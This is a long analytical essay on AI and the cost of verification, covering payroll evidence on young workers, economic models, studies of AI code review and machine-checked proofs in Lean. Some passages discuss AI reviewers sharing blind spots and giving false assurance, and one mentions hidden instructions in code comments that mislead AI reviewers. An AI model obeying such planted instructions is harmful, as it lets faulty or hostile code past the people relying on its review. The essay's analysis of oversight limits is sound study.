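The paper also treats experience in two incompatible ways. More experience makes checks cheaper in the junior loop but more expensive in a later section, where experts' pay rises faster than their speed. If pay grew with the square of experience, a checker with twice the experience would work twice as fast for four times the hourly wage, so each check would cost twice as much. Taken literally, the model would then imply that losing experts makes checking cheaper. The conflict arises because S stands for both one checker's experience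 and the whole economy's stock of it. An individual expert can be expensive while a general shortage of experts makes everyone's checks even more expensive.

The "codifier's curse" affects people who are already experts. When the finance manager rejects a budget line and writes down why, that note can become training data, as can lawyers' edits to contracts and programmers' comments on code. The model adds β × T_nm to the stock of knowledge, where T_nm is the time experts spend steering and checking AI and β is the fraction of it that firms manage to record, and a larger stock makes automation cheaper. An expert who refused to take part would gain little, because a competitor with similar knowledge would take the fee.

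This second effect weakens the case that human checking will stay scarce. If experts' corrections can teach AI to write a budget, they can probably also teach it to check one, or at least to catch the kinds of mistakes experts have often corrected.

### What the early-career hiring figures show

The best-known evidence for the missing junior loop comes from ADP payroll records, which cover millions of US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026) uses these records to track employment up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do, is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

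The 19% gap compares exposed young workers with less exposed ones, so it does not mean that employment of the exposed group fell by 19%. If employment of the less exposed group had grown from 100 to 110, the gap would put the exposed group at about 89. According to the news site Silicon Canals, employment among workers of all ages rose by about 4% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

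The 19% and the 16% that Catalini, Hui and Wu cite are measured differently. The 16% comes from the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which adjusted for shocks at individual firms. The commentator 冷眸 (2026) reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* that the gap on the newer measure was about 15% in July 2025. It has therefore widened by about four percentage points in a year. 冷眸 attributes the gap mainly to firms hiring fewer beginners, not to layoffs.

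Some details suggest that AI is a cause. In the November 2025 version, the changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting the worker. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that among home health aides, whose work AI barely affects, the youngest have gained more jobs than any other age group.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, for several reasons. The gap shrinks when they take education into account. Part of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys. The results also depend on how they adjust for each firm's overall hiring.

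*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. This held even when counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll figures, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a hospital adds to the gap but isn't unemployed.

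Both studies count jobs, and neither tests whether anyone has become worse at checking. The evidence supports reasonably well the first link in the junior loop, that exposed occupations have fewer beginners. It does not yet cover the later links, because someone who missed out on a first job in 2023 might not have become a senior reviewer until the 2030s.

### Whether human checking stays scarce

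Human checking is scarce in this model partly by definition. Once a program can carry out a check, such as running a test on code, that check counts as ordinary production, so human checking includes only what machines can't yet check. Wentworth objected to the appeal to NP on similar grounds, and here too the important question is how large the remaining category is and how fast it shrinks.

The paper assumes that the cost of doing work falls faster than the cost of checking it, but doesn't estimate either over time. Murray's account of the model for MIT's business school, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, cites the rise in AI coding tools' scores on the benchmark SWE-bench from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. This is evidence that AI got better at doing the work, but it is an odd example of a checking shortage because software tests grade SWE-bench answers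 automatically.

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to turn to AI checkers as human ones become expensive, and they warn that this creates false confidence. The verifier in the budget example missed 4 of the 20 wrong lines. A second verifier with the same error rate would miss about one of those 4 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same blind spots, it would miss all 4, while the company believed that it had checked everything twice.

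In the model, replacing human checkers with AI multiplies the speed at which AI systems drift from what people want by a factor κ. The paper assumes that κ is far above 1 but doesn't estimate it, although researchers can measure shared errors among AI models that judge work. The factor also compares AI checking with human checking, whereas in the runaway risk zone the alternative is no check at all. There, a verifier that catches 16 errors out of 20 is an improvement, whatever errors it misses. It does harm if it reassures the company enough to release work it would otherwise have held back or given to a person. A company can also make shared errors less likely by giving the verifier evidence that the producer didn't have, such as bank records.

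### Chains of AI checkers

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) describes how companies might get around the shortage of human checking. One AI model writes a clinical note, another checks the facts, a third checks that the note follows policy, and people see only the cases that the models flag. Hua would prefer to keep human judgement in place, but thinks that ordinary industrial logic favours the chain of models, because companies usually automate bottlenecks.

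Suppose a chain handles 1,000 documents, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. People read the 125 flagged documents instead of all 1,000, and the 20 wrong documents it missed go out unread.

Reviewers who see only the flagged cases can't discover those 20, so they can't tell whether the chain is getting worse. They would also have to read a sample of the 875 unflagged documents. A random sample of 50 would turn up about one error on average, which is enough for a rough warning over several months but not for a precise error rate. With the 125 flagged documents, that makes 175 to read instead of 1,000, so human checking can be scarce even when the number of human checkers is cut sharply.

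### Restrepo's economy, in which AI does all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about people's importance. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, and its value rises without limit if the amount of it stays fixed while the economy grows. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He assumes that AI can eventually do any task with a finite amount of computing, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

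On these assumptions, AI ends up doing all bottleneck work. If AI did everything except checking, and checking was essential, the other work would keep expanding while the amount of checking stayed the same. Each additional check would then become more and more valuable, until it was worth using computers for checking, however inefficient they were at it.

People can still earn wages in this economy, but no more than the value of the computing needed to replace them. If an hour of a finance manager's hardest work takes computing worth $50, the manager earns at most $50 an hour, however rich everyone else becomes. As machines supply more computing, labour's share of income falls towards zero. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, people can earn up to half of total income. If machines supply 9,900 units, people can earn at most 1%.

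Restrepo suggests that decision-making may be a bottleneck and that design and judicial work may be supplementary, but he calls these examples only illustrative. On these examples, people might keep doing creative work longer than supervisory work, though without rising pay.

Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that Restrepo overlooks the cost of trusting AI's work, and that people "will indeed be missed". The two sides differ mainly in their assumptions. Restrepo assumes that AI systems need no human guidance, so his model has no checking problem, while Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that AI checkers are unreliable. A law requiring a human signature would also violate Restrepo's first assumption, since no amount of computing could replace the signatory.

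Both models could hold at different times. Restrepo shows that if automation has to wait for new methods rather than more computing power, workers can earn a large premium for their last remaining task that AI can't yet do, then lose it suddenly once AI can. The high pay that Catalini, Hui and Wu expect for expert checkers may be such a premium. Restrepo's result describes a distant limit and gives no dates, so a 40-year-old manager can't use it to judge whether the premium will last until retirement.

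### The work of saying what is wanted

Jacky Liang's model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* puts the work of deciding what to ask for into a formula, alongside the work of checking. Liang treats a task as E separate decisions. A fraction ν of them are new, in the sense that the AI can't guess what the person wants. Human effort is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the effort per decision of checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. If AI checks perfectly, checking and correcting can fall to zero, but somebody still has to specify the new decisions. Knowing whether a budget is right, Liang argues, doesn't tell anyone what the right budget is.

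Another formula in the paper gives checking a larger effect. When 30% of decisions are new, human effort per decision is 0.37 with no automatic check and 0.08 with a perfect one. Most of the reduction is in the effort of specifying what people want, which falls from 0.30 to 0.06, because an AI that can test its own attempts can find out by trial and error much of what people would otherwise need to tell it. This applies only to tasks where the test already captures what people want.

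Liang concludes that better AI reduces the effort per decision, but that total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. In the simulations, doubling the task almost exactly doubled the effort. That result was largely built in, because the model fixes the share of new decisions in advance, and Liang says the simulations don't prove the conclusion. Liang thinks the conclusion is most likely to fail if AI learns during the task. If the chance that a decision is new fell as 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far, 100 decisions would need about 5 instructions and 10,000 would need only about 10. If the chance stayed at 30%, they would need 30 and 3,000.

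The model also gives a reason to expect less human checking as AI becomes more reliable. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, a person has to check the work every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error-free stretch between checks above 80%. At 99.9%, the interval is 223 steps, so a task of 10,000 steps needs about 45 human checks instead of about 455.

For jobs, the effort per decision matters at least as much as how effort grows. In Liang's simulations, a more capable AI that corrects most of its own mistakes reduces human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, while the share of new decisions stays the same. A finance department would then need fewer than half as many people to handle the same number of budgets, unless the company found more for them to do.

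## Software: reviewing code that AI writes

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect human checking to become scarce once AI makes work cheap to produce. Software is the best place to look for this, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and what happened to it later. OpenAI's coding agent Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-hosting site GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Most teams have a colleague read each pull request before adding it to the program.

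### From code to release

A programmer saves related edits as a commit, a labelled bundle that anyone can undo later. One or more commits make up a pull request. Automated tests run on it, a colleague reads the changed lines and asks for corrections, and then somebody merges it into the main program. The team periodically packages the main program as a release, the numbered version that users install. If a merged change causes trouble, a programmer can revert (undo) it, usually with another pull request.

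Suppose an online shop wants to give 10% off orders over $100, but the code also gives it to orders of exactly $100. The mistake is one character (>= instead of >), and someone reading 300 lines could easily miss it. A test that places an order of exactly $100 would catch it, but somebody has to think of that test, because tests cover only the cases they contain. A formal proof covers every case, but it only shows that the code matches a written specification.

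Now suppose the shop meant $100 before tax, and the programmer assumed the figure included tax. Tests written by the same programmer or AI model will probably contain the same assumption and pass. A colleague who knows the shop's terms could spot the error by reading the code. Readers can also notice that a change duplicates existing code or deletes something another team needs. Tests are output checks, but a good reader also does some of the input checking.

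Human reviewers often comment to understand a change rather than to point out errors. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why it removed a dummy login credential. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect.

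### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed record of how AI affects code review comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

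The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, and they can't tell how much of it AI caused. They also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

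Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI, which within months covered more pull requests than human reviewers did.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
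| With automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People at this company were therefore reviewing more code than before, but the amount of code grew much faster.

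Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, which suggests that the lighter review did not let many more bad changes through. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slow damage, because somebody has to notice and trace a fault before reverting a change, and teams often fix the fault with a new change instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had written. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it didn't limit spending on AI tools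 and had many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and wasn't statistically significant.

Managers had the largest proportional gain. They produced about 86% more pull requests when they adopted AI, probably because people who had written little code began to write more. Some supervisors thus returned to writing code, although Frey expected AI to move work from producing to supervising.

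*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests in open-source projects receive no review. People who did get involved often steered the AI agent instead of judging the code independently.

### From more code to more releases

A merged pull request is an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's effect reaches software that users can install. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two for up to 30 weeks after adoption. They chose the earlier year because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

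AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete alone | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | about 180% |
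| Pull requests | 11% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | about 30% |

The right-hand column sums separate estimates. For commits, Demirer and colleagues add estimated gains of 36% from autocomplete, 109% from interactive agents and 34% from autonomous agents. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the total of about 180% was not measured in any single group of developers.

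Developers may also adopt new tools just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the effect. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the gain from agents.

However, the number of releases may understate the benefit. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year even if AI doubles what goes into each one.

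### The weak link and the 0.25 elasticity

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling percentages with the idea of a weak link. When a product needs several steps, speeding up one of them helps only until another step limits output. A car factory that doubles its supply of bodies but has no extra engines can't sell twice as many cars.

How much the slow step limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is above 1, a large supply of one can mostly replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next, which is close to fixed proportions.

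Suppose the output of one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Take a single review stage that gives equal weight to the code coming in and the reviewers' effort, so θ = 0.5. If AI doubles the code, the formula gives (0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3), or about 1.21. Twice as much code produces 21% more finished work. If the supply of code is unlimited, the first term shrinks to zero and the result is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. In this example no amount of extra code can raise output by more than 26% unless the company also finds more reviewing time or makes reviewing faster.

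The equal weights are only for illustration. The model fits the autocomplete figures best with θ at about 0.75, which lets each stage pass on more of the gain. Doubling the input then raises output by 43%, and an unlimited supply raises it by 59%. But the code goes through five such stages after it is written, and each one reduces the gain further. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code, the formula gives increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the later stages, compared with measured increases of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

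That is a good fit for a model with only two adjustable numbers, but both numbers come from data on people using autocomplete in 2022. For interactive agents, the same values underpredict the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds, because agents also do some of the work at the later stages. Demirer and colleagues accept that the bottleneck moves as AI improves. In their model, AI output has no value until a person has reviewed it, except where AI takes over a stage completely. The company that He and colleagues studied was merging about a third of its pull requests without human review.

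The figures don't prove that review is the weak link, either. Between a pull request and a release, people also decide which features to include, fit them together and prepare the launch, and the data don't separate these jobs from reviewing.

### Apps without users

The extra releases haven't led to more use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to around 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. Downloads of new Android apps also stayed flat, while downloads of new Chrome extensions continued an earlier decline. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

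One explanation extends the weak-link idea. AI may have made apps easier to publish without speeding up the work of testing them, polishing them and adapting them to what people want. Easier coding may also have brought in weak projects that nobody would have bothered to finish before. But Demirer and colleagues can't rule out that the new apps are as good as the old ones and that users have no more attention to give. Search rankings and recommendations have limited room, so each new app gets less of it.

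It may also be too early to tell, since the data cover barely a year of coding agents and apps take time to find an audience. Some of the new apps may exist because of demand for AI products, not because coding became easier. Ratings and downloads only roughly measure how much people value an app, and the figures leave out software that companies build for internal use. Flat usage has so many possible causes that it is weak evidence about whether the code was properly checked.

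### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how well AI can review code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that each introduced a known bug into an open-source Python project. The best reviewer found about 33% of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, even though the AI models that graded its comments rated 78% of them useful. A team that judged it by its comments alone would think well of it. Pereira and colleagues advise companies to let AI assist human reviewers but not decide what to merge.

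Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, asked when a company could let AI both write and review code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged, and people had found the other half only afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments on each review. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, which is five months older, identified 47.7%.

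Much of the difference between 33% and 72% seems to come from the age of the models and the choice of bugs. The strongest model that Pereira and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and all their bugs had got past review and into the program. Both tests included a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, which found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the bugs in the other benchmark that people had found only after merging. Opus 5 found 64.2% of that second group. One-third is therefore a fair figure for the models of a year ago, but it is out of date for deciding what AI can review now.

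The table turns Yang and colleagues' percentages into numbers of bugs.

| Reviewer | Of 500 bugs that people caught before merging | Of 500 bugs found after merging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Opus 5 alone | 398 | 321 | 719 |
| Both | 500 | 321 | 821 |

The human total is 50% because the benchmark contains 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed, so it doesn't measure how well people review. With 800 caught and 200 missed, people would have scored 80% and Opus 5 about 77%. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. The separate columns are more useful than the total because they show that adding Opus 5 to human review catches 321 more bugs, and that then removing the people loses 102.

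The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request, and the graders checked only whether one of them described the known bug. The other comments might have been valuable warnings or mistaken objections to sound code.

When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually looked in the right place but misjudged what they saw. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2% and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Running code can help. While reviewing a change to a video downloader, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on nine livestream pages and found that it worked on only two.

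Wrong explanations can mislead AI reviewers as well as human ones. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a code comment both stated what it was meant to do.

AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on 800 further bugs from two very large code repositories at one company. In the open-source projects, 46% of bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 23% at the company, where a reviewer more often had to know the rest of the system. That difference explains only about a fifth of the drop. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies can do without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Large changes and changes that mix several kinds of work need more attention because AI reviewers miss more in them.

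### Which suggestions programmers accept

Programmers adopt a far smaller share of suggestions from AI reviewers than from people. In the open-source conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, they adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. For suggested fixes to defects, the rates were 16.7% and 53.7%.

But AI's low adoption rate doesn't mean its contribution was small, because AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people only 25,673. Programmers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI and about 14,500 from people. Among fixes for defects, the numbers were roughly 5,500 and 330. This comparison overstates AI's relative contribution, because it counts only suggestions that include replacement code, and people often describe a problem and leave the author to fix it.

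Programmers left some 73,000 AI suggestions unused, and someone had to consider each one or risk ignoring it. They seem to have ignored many, since at least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. Adoption is therefore a poor measure of whether a suggestion was right. The AI suggestions that programmers adopted also added more length and complexity to the code than those from people. The data end in November 2025, so they don't cover the models that did best in Yang and colleagues' test.

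The extra reading may be one reason AI review hasn't relieved reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Those who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Another possible explanation is that the developers with the most to review were the most likely to use AI, which would hide a real benefit.

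### The case for ending human code review

Organisations disagree about whether people need to read code. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from the security group OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest argument for StrongDM's side, starting from the weakness of human review. It cites a 2015 Microsoft paper which concluded that reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors, and other research showing that most of their comments concern style, small improvements and questions about intent.

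Monperrus argues that AI-written code makes this weakness worse because it looks plausible even where it is wrong. Reviewers see tidy code and passing tests, and approve the code because real scrutiny would take too long. As agents write more, the review queue grows and reviewers check less carefully. Companies that keep requiring human review therefore slow themselves down and get only false assurance.

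Agents, by contrast, can work at any hour, examining the whole file, its tests and its history, then fixing a fault and rerunning the tests. Monperrus thinks they can also take over the other purposes of review by enforcing style rules and writing explanations for colleagues. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change can wait more than a day for a reply. As agents catch more bugs, fewer remain for people to find, but human review still takes as much time.

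Monperrus would have an independent agent review most changes, while people would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. Developers would spend more of their time specifying what they want.

The claim that people miss deep bugs holds up well. Half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection had got past review, and people did relatively worse than AI on severe bugs and reliability faults, though they did better on maintainability, meaning how easy the code will be to change later. People's misses are a reason to add AI review, but they justify removing human review only if the bugs that only people catch cost less than the hours spent finding them. Missing 102 of 500 bugs may be acceptable for a page that shows opening hours, but probably not for a payroll system.

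Monperrus relies heavily on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where agents resolve more than 80% of the tasks. But the evidence about reviewing comes mostly from much older systems. A few months later, Yang and colleagues published results that support the argument better than anything Monperrus could cite in June 2026.

He and colleagues' data support the point about volume more than the one about rubber-stamping. Reviewers at that company approved about half of all pull requests without comment even before the target. AI-written changes then drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers had too much code of every kind to review, and they weren't approving AI code more readily than human code.

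Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, and suggests using several independent reviewers. Zhong and colleagues found few conversations in which AI reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. Even different models evidently miss many of the same bugs. Yang and colleagues combined reviews from three leading models, each of which had found between 47% and 49% of the bugs discovered after the code was merged. If the models' misses had been unrelated, the three together would have found about 86%. The combined review found 52.8% and cost more than three times as much as a single review. Part of the shortfall may be correct findings that were lost when another agent combined the reviews.

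An attacker can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a comment or other text within the code. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. The Selenium case suggests that a mistaken comment can sometimes mislead an AI reviewer even without an attacker.

One objection to dropping human review is that only people can judge whether a change suits the long-term design. Monperrus replies that design belongs in separate documents and meetings before anyone writes code. That is sensible advice, but developers seem to be doing less of this. In Newman and colleagues' survey, more developers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less in advance. In interviews, developers explained that AI lets them quickly build a design and see whether it works. Colleagues then first see the design in the pull request, so dropping human review would remove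 the check on it.

Reviewers already spend more of their effort on such questions. Of the 322 developers who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Most also said they put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. These are opinions from one company, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, but they fit the expectation that input checks will outlast output checks. The answers also raise a concern about training future reviewers, because 50% said review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, while 28% disagreed.

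## Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

Unlike a software test, a mathematical proof covers every case. A computer can check each step if the author writes the proof in a formal language, one with exact rules. AI now writes such proofs quickly, which has made mathematics the field where checking finished work is easiest and most reliable. People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the statement they meant.

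### How Lean checks a one-line theorem

Many recent AI proofs come in Lean, which is both a formal language and a program that checks proofs. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

The part in brackets introduces n, which can be any natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The statement is n + 0 = n. The proof is the single word `rfl`, which means the two sides are the same by definition.

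To check that n + 0 = n, Lean uses its definition of addition, which includes the rule that n + 0 is n. The rule turns the left side into n, so the sides match and Lean accepts the proof. If someone changed the statement to n + 0 = n + 1, the sides wouldn't match and Lean would report an error.

`rfl` fails on the statement 0 + n = n, even though it looks just as obvious. The rule that applies depends on whether n is zero, and here n could be any natural number. The proof needs two steps. The first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + n = n holds for some number n, the second rule gives 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1, so the statement also holds for the next number. Together these steps cover every natural number.

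In longer proofs, people and AI models write in shorthand, which Lean expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then tests each step against a fixed list of rules. Readers don't have to trust the proof's author, because the kernel rejects any wrong step. But the kernel itself has to be right, so programmers have written independent versions to compare with it. As Lee (2026) points out in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a checked proof also shows only that its statement follows from the axioms it uses. Axioms are statements accepted without proof, and a false one could make anything provable.

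Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. Lee's example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team worked from December 2020 to July 2022 to formalize one difficult theorem. In autumn 2026, the mathematician Scott Armstrong and collaborators formalized a well-known theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of Lean. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that a 145-page paper he had co-written took about 36 hours. These are different theorems, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain so large a change.

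### Proofs that nobody had to read first

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. The proof came with a certificate, a version that Lean can check. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody seemed to have understood any of the new proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. A referee might well have sent such a paper back, but the certificate allowed the proof to be checked without a referee.

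On 20 November, using AI heavily, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in finite time without any outside force. Tao (2026) explains the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof starts from an approximate solution that a computer finds numerically, then shows rigorously that an exact solution exists nearby.

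Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Instead of a conventional paper, he published a short note and 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line every two seconds for 40 hours a week would need about four and a half years to get through them. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), an MIT mathematician reports that one independently written kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

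Reliable checking also makes it easier to divide the work. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), mathematicians can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine the solutions, confident that each piece is correct. Large numbers of AI agents can do the same without having to trust one another.

Many AI results still lack a proof that a computer can check. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 results. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

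### Whether the statement says what people meant

For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with this in two steps. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers then put that statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. This automatic comparison was useful only because people had vetted the original.

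Alpöge also proved the hypothesis for a larger family of functions, for which he had to write some of the statements himself. Under these statements, all the zeros in a certain region have real part ½. Some of the functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0, which the hypothesis doesn't cover. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that a strict inequality excludes these zeros. If the inequality had also allowed a real part of 0, the statement would have been false, the same kind of mistake as the shop discount that also applied to orders of exactly $100.

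A false statement at least tends to give itself away, because nobody can find a valid proof of it. An error that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Suppose a finance department wants to prove that it never overspends, and writes:

`theorem never_overspent (budget spent : Nat) : 0 ≤ budget - spent := Nat.zero_le _`

Lean accepts this, but the theorem doesn't rule out overspending. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a department that spends $5 million out of $3 million also satisfies the theorem. The department should have used `Int`, which includes negative numbers. The statement would then be false, since nothing in it limits spending, and Lean would reject the proof. The kernel works correctly in both cases. The mistake is in the choice of number type, and a reader has to know how Lean subtracts to notice it.

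A correct formal statement can also answer a less interesting question. In September OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that mathematicians expected this version to be much easier than the one without a force, and that some disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal problem. Liu's other example is the Jacobian conjecture, which an AI-assisted counterexample disproved in July for three or more dimensions. Experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which was still open in November.

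Mathematicians often want more than the answer, even when the question is the right one. In a post on 3 September, Tao wrote that a Navier–Stokes solution would barely change weather forecasting, and worried that a mostly AI-generated proof could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. His November post listed the new results in order of how well people had "digested" them, with the 17-million-line proof last.

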